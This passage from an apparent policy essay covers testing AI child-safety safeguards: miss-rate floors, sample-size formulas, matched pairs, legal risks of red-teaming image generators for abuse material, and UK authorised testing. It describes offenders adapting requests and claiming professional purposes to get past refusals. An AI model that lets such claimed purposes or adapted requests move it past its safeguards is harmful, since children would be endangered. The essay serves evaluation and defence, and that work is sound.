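2. It refuses at least a fixed share of prohibited requests, such as 99.9%, and does no worse on them than the current version.

The company shouldn't combine the results into one score, because a large drop in false refusals could hide a rise in missed prohibited requests. In the table, changing the old filter from strict to lenient raises its average accuracy on legitimate and prohibited requests from about 92% to 98%, but it misses roughly 20 times as many prohibited requests.

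The second condition needs both the fixed floor and the comparison with the previous version. Without the floor, each version could be slightly worse than the last. Most tests cannot detect a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the miss rate, but ten such rises would take it from 0.1% to 0.3%. The comparison is needed because a model that misses 0.01% of prohibited requests could otherwise become ten times worse and still meet the floor.

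Before release, developers should fix every miss that testers find, even if the model meets a floor of 99.9%. The floor sets how strong the evidence must be that any undiscovered misses are rare. After a fix, testers need new requests, because the fix may work only on the old ones.

### How many tests are enough?

After 3,000 independent tests in which a model answers no prohibited requests, its true miss rate could still be about 0.1%. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3 ÷ n. At a miss rate of 0.1%, a product that received 100,000 prohibited requests a month would answer about 100 of them.

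Even a good model can fail this test, since one with a true miss rate of 0.01% would miss at least once in 3,000 tests about a quarter of the time. A team under pressure might then rerun the test until the model passes, which would make the pass meaningless. Testers should set the number of tests in advance and report every run.

Comparing two versions takes many more tests. The usual approximation for the number needed per version is:

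n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the current miss rate and p₂ is the higher rate the tester wants to detect. In a one-sided test, 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to p₂. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 18,500 tests per version. With only 3,000 per version, the tester would expect about three misses from one version and six from the other, and would detect the doubling only about one time in four.

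False refusals are more common than misses, so they are much easier to measure. By the same formula, about 340 legitimate questions per version are enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5%. A team with a small budget can therefore show that its new model refuses fewer legitimate questions, but it has little chance of noticing if misses have doubled. A finding of "no significant difference" in misses is very weak evidence that the model is still safe.

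Testers can run fewer tests by giving both versions the same requests and looking at where the results differ. In the best case, this cuts the number of tests by more than half.

The calculations also assume that the test requests are a fair sample of what offenders will send. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that offenders work together to get round safeguards. A miss rate measured on a fixed set of requests may therefore understate the rate for offenders who keep adapting theirs. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn, want formal guarantees about what a model can produce, but nobody yet knows how to provide them.

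### What matched pairs add

A matched pair is two test items with similar vocabulary, one legitimate and one that the model must refuse. The legitimate item might be a school nurse's request for a leaflet on early puberty, while the other would mention the same age and body parts but ask for something prohibited. Testers can refer to the prohibited item by a label in their results and never publish its wording.

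The model gets credit for a pair only if it answers the legitimate item and refuses the other. A model that reacts only to vocabulary will treat both items alike, so it will get half the individual items right but none of the pairs.

Matched pairs can also show why a new version of a model refuses less often. Suppose the current version refuses both items in 30 of 100 pairs. If the new version answers both items in ten of those pairs, it has become more permissive, and the developer shouldn't release it. If it answers only the legitimate item in those ten, it has become better at telling legitimate requests from prohibited ones.

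A few hundred pairs can't establish a miss rate as low as 0.1%, so the company still needs the larger test. It also has to keep the pairs out of its training data, or the model may learn the answers. One solution is to publish the legitimate items, which are ordinary questions, and leave the others with a specialist organisation that runs the test and returns only the scores.

Pairs of transformation requests are as hard to build as training examples of them. Both requests in a pair can contain the same instruction, such as to summarize a passage, so they differ only in text that the developer shouldn't write.

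### Legal risk for testers in the United States

Testing for false refusals is legally simple because the questions and the correct answers are lawful. Testing whether a model fails to refuse prohibited requests is much harder, especially with image generators, because the tester has to request a prohibited image and a model that fails the test creates one. In *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, says that such a tester is technically requesting the production of child pornography and then possessing it.

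Using a computer to create CSAM of real children has been a federal crime for almost 30 years, according to Stanford CIS (2025). Images of wholly invented children have more legal protection, but a tester can't know in advance whether a generator's output will resemble a real child. Section 230, which protects online companies from many claims over what users post, doesn't apply to federal crimes.

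Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a study Pfefferkorn co-wrote, for which researchers interviewed 52 people. She told Hendrix that they found a lot of fear about this kind of testing. Employees don't want to risk prison for doing their jobs, and companies fear both prosecution and bad publicity.

Kale and colleagues summarise who may do what, mainly from a US perspective:

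| Group | See CSAM | Use hashes of it | Train a model on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and providers | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines, such as NCMEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The police are allowed to test whether an image generator can produce abuse images, but Kale and colleagues note that they may lack the money or technical expertise. AI companies have both but aren't allowed to run these tests. Hotlines can help build detection tools, but they can't run these tests either. There is also no standard test set, because most of the people who would use one aren't allowed to look at it.

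Pfefferkorn's main proposal is a narrow safe harbour, a law that would let companies test their models for this purpose without fear of prosecution. In a January 2026 article for The New York Times, quoted in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that current law does not distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. She also called for immediate hearings in Congress, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

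Other kinds of protection would be weaker. Tech Policy Press reports that the Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute such testing. The department adopted a similar policy in 2022 against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A later administration could withdraw the letter or revoke an executive order. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn doubts this would work for the whole industry.

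State laws can't solve the problem either. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, and OpenAI has supported a New York bill that it says would protect proactive work against AI-generated abuse material, but neither state can protect a tester from federal charges. An AI company can promise not to ban or sue researchers who break its usage policy in good faith, the kind of protection discussed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), but it can't protect them from state or federal prosecution.

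A safe harbour could also attract offenders who pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a particular company's employees and contractors. That would help, but a law should also require secure storage, limits on what testers generate and quick deletion, because genuine employees can misuse their access too.

### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

The UK has gone further. Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" or faced "significant legal risk" if they tested whether AI could produce CSAM. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

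Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the government create a legal defence for people it authorises to test whether technology can be used to make prohibited material. The defence can cover offences involving indecent photographs of children, among others. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it and withdraw it. It can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

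This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but no one can test under it until ministers make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve under section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. As of early December 2026, ministers do not appear to have made any. A British company that tested an image generator today would therefore still take the legal risk that Hanson described.

The effect of authorised testing will depend on its conditions. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute, a government body, says it expects ministers to authorise only a small number of organisations. It is working with the Home Office on rules to stop material leaking, set the limits of each test and protect researchers' wellbeing. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gives AI developers and charities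 such as the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of possible testers.

A separate government factsheet, also called *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the defence could let authorised organisations possess AI models that offenders have adapted to make CSAM. Testers could then study these models as well as mainstream products.

The law permits testing but doesn't require it, and the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. The defence is also for testing technology that might create prohibited material, so it may not help a company that wants to measure how often a detection classifier misses real CSAM.

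### Lawful substitutes

Text-only tests are the most practical substitute when testing chatbots. US child pornography law concerns images, so a chatbot that fails a text test usually hasn't produced CSAM in the legal sense, although obscenity law can still apply. Testers can keep requests short and abstract, stop a response as soon as the model begins to comply, and record only whether it complied or refused. They need legal advice in each country because some laws, such as Canada's, cover some written material. In Britain, Hanson extended the planned defence to tests for text such as advice on grooming.

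A product whose chatbot reliably refuses written requests may still have weak safeguards on its image generator. Some developers test image safeguards on harmless stand-ins. Kale and colleagues, for example, used blonde hair and eyeglasses to study how image generators combine features they have learned separately. A developer could try to block that combination and count how often the block fails. The same test could measure false refusals by checking whether the model still draws blonde people without glasses. But success on this test doesn't establish how well a safeguard will work on abuse material, and children's medical images are harder still. Kale and colleagues give them as an example of material in which the features a safeguard tries to separate are entangled.

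Specialist partners can test detection classifiers on real CSAM and return only the error rates, but this is slow. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Tech Policy Press that when a model performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who can legally store and review CSAM. Thorn would do more testing of its own if the legal limits were clearer.

The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* recommends realistic tests that stay within the law, but the law currently prohibits the most realistic test of an image generator. A company that relies on substitute tests should say so when it publishes a miss rate and leave a larger margin above its floor. If it can't test a change to its image generator well enough, it should keep the stricter version. It can still improve text answers about rashes and puberty, which it can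 test much more thoroughly.

### Safeguards around an exception

The best safeguard is to limit what the model may write, as OpenAI does by allowing only factual, non-graphic answers. Checking the finished answer can catch mistakes before the user sees them. This check should use the same standard whether or not the user claims to be a doctor.

Specialists can approve subjects in advance, since they can't approve every answer during a conversation. Before a company makes an exception for questions about genital symptoms, paediatricians could read several hundred sample answers and mark any that are inaccurate, too vague or more detailed than necessary. Survivors' organisations could do the same for answers about reporting abuse.

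Decisions about accounts need individual review, and British platforms may soon have to make more of them. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that the regulator Ofcom has finalised rules that will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Large platforms would have to look for previously unseen CSAM in public posts, and platforms that host users' content would have to permanently ban adults they find sharing CSAM. The exceptions to the ban include victims and potentially people who promptly report images they didn't want. A classifier can't recognise either group from the file alone, so trained staff should decide before a ban becomes permanent.

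OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards. A staged release, which at first gives the new version to only a small share of users, adds a useful step between the two. Suppose a product receives 200,000 legitimate questions about children and 20,000 prohibited requests a month, and 1% of users get the new version. That version will receive about 2,000 legitimate questions a month, enough to measure false refusals, but only 200 prohibited requests. Even if it refuses all 200, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%.

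A staged release therefore can't show that a model meets the floor and shouldn't replace testing beforehand, but it does limit the damage from a serious fault. If the new version missed 5% of prohibited requests, it would answer about ten in that month instead of 1,000. The company should withdraw that version after the first confirmed miss, without waiting for a statistically significant result.

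After release, OpenAI has to look for both false refusals and prohibited requests that the model failed to refuse. Its reviewers see only what a classifier has flagged, so they won't see a parent's question that the model refused without a flag, or a prohibited request that the classifier also missed. Reading a random sample of refusals, with account details removed, would reveal false refusals with fairly little effort.

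Reviewers will find more misses by checking answers that scored just below the classifier's threshold and following up reports from users and hotlines than by sampling at random. If one answer in 100,000 breaks the prohibition, they would have to read about 100,000 random answers to find one. But a targeted sample can't give the overall miss rate, so finding fewer misses doesn't prove that the model has become safer.

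### False claims of purpose

People who want prohibited content have a reason to lie about why they want it, and they can learn from a published exception which purposes the company accepts. Some of these lies will succeed. This is a serious argument for having no exceptions, especially when a single mistake can harm a child.

Lying about one's purpose gains nothing if the exception depends on what the answer contains instead of why the user is asking. Someone pretending to be a paediatrician gets only the factual, non-sexual advice that any parent would get. Removing the exception would deny parents that advice without making prohibited content any harder to get, because the model must refuse to produce it either way.

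This reply assumes that the model follows the rule. In practice, a claimed profession might make the model more likely to answer a request it should refuse. Testers can check this by comparing the miss rates for requests with and without a stated purpose. If stating a purpose raises the rate, the company shouldn't release the model, even if its average still meets the floor.

The reply is also incomplete because an answer can be non-sexual and still dangerous. Parents need to know how abusers gain a child's trust, but detailed instructions for doing so would help an abuser without containing any sexual content. The model therefore has to consider the whole conversation and check whether its answer would help someone reach, manipulate or harm a child, as well as whether it sexualises one. Explaining the warning signs and how to respond to them gives parents what they need without providing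 a method for gaining a child's trust.

The reply fails completely when a legitimate task requires the prohibited material itself. A court may need an exact translation of a text that sexualises a child, and an authorised tester may need to find out whether a generator produces abuse images. No harmless version of the output would serve either purpose, so whether to produce it depends on who receives it. Pfefferkorn's safe harbour and the British scheme both limit permission to identified people. A public chatbot can't verify anyone's identity or authority during a conversation, so it should refuse these tasks and leave them to people with legal permission to do them.
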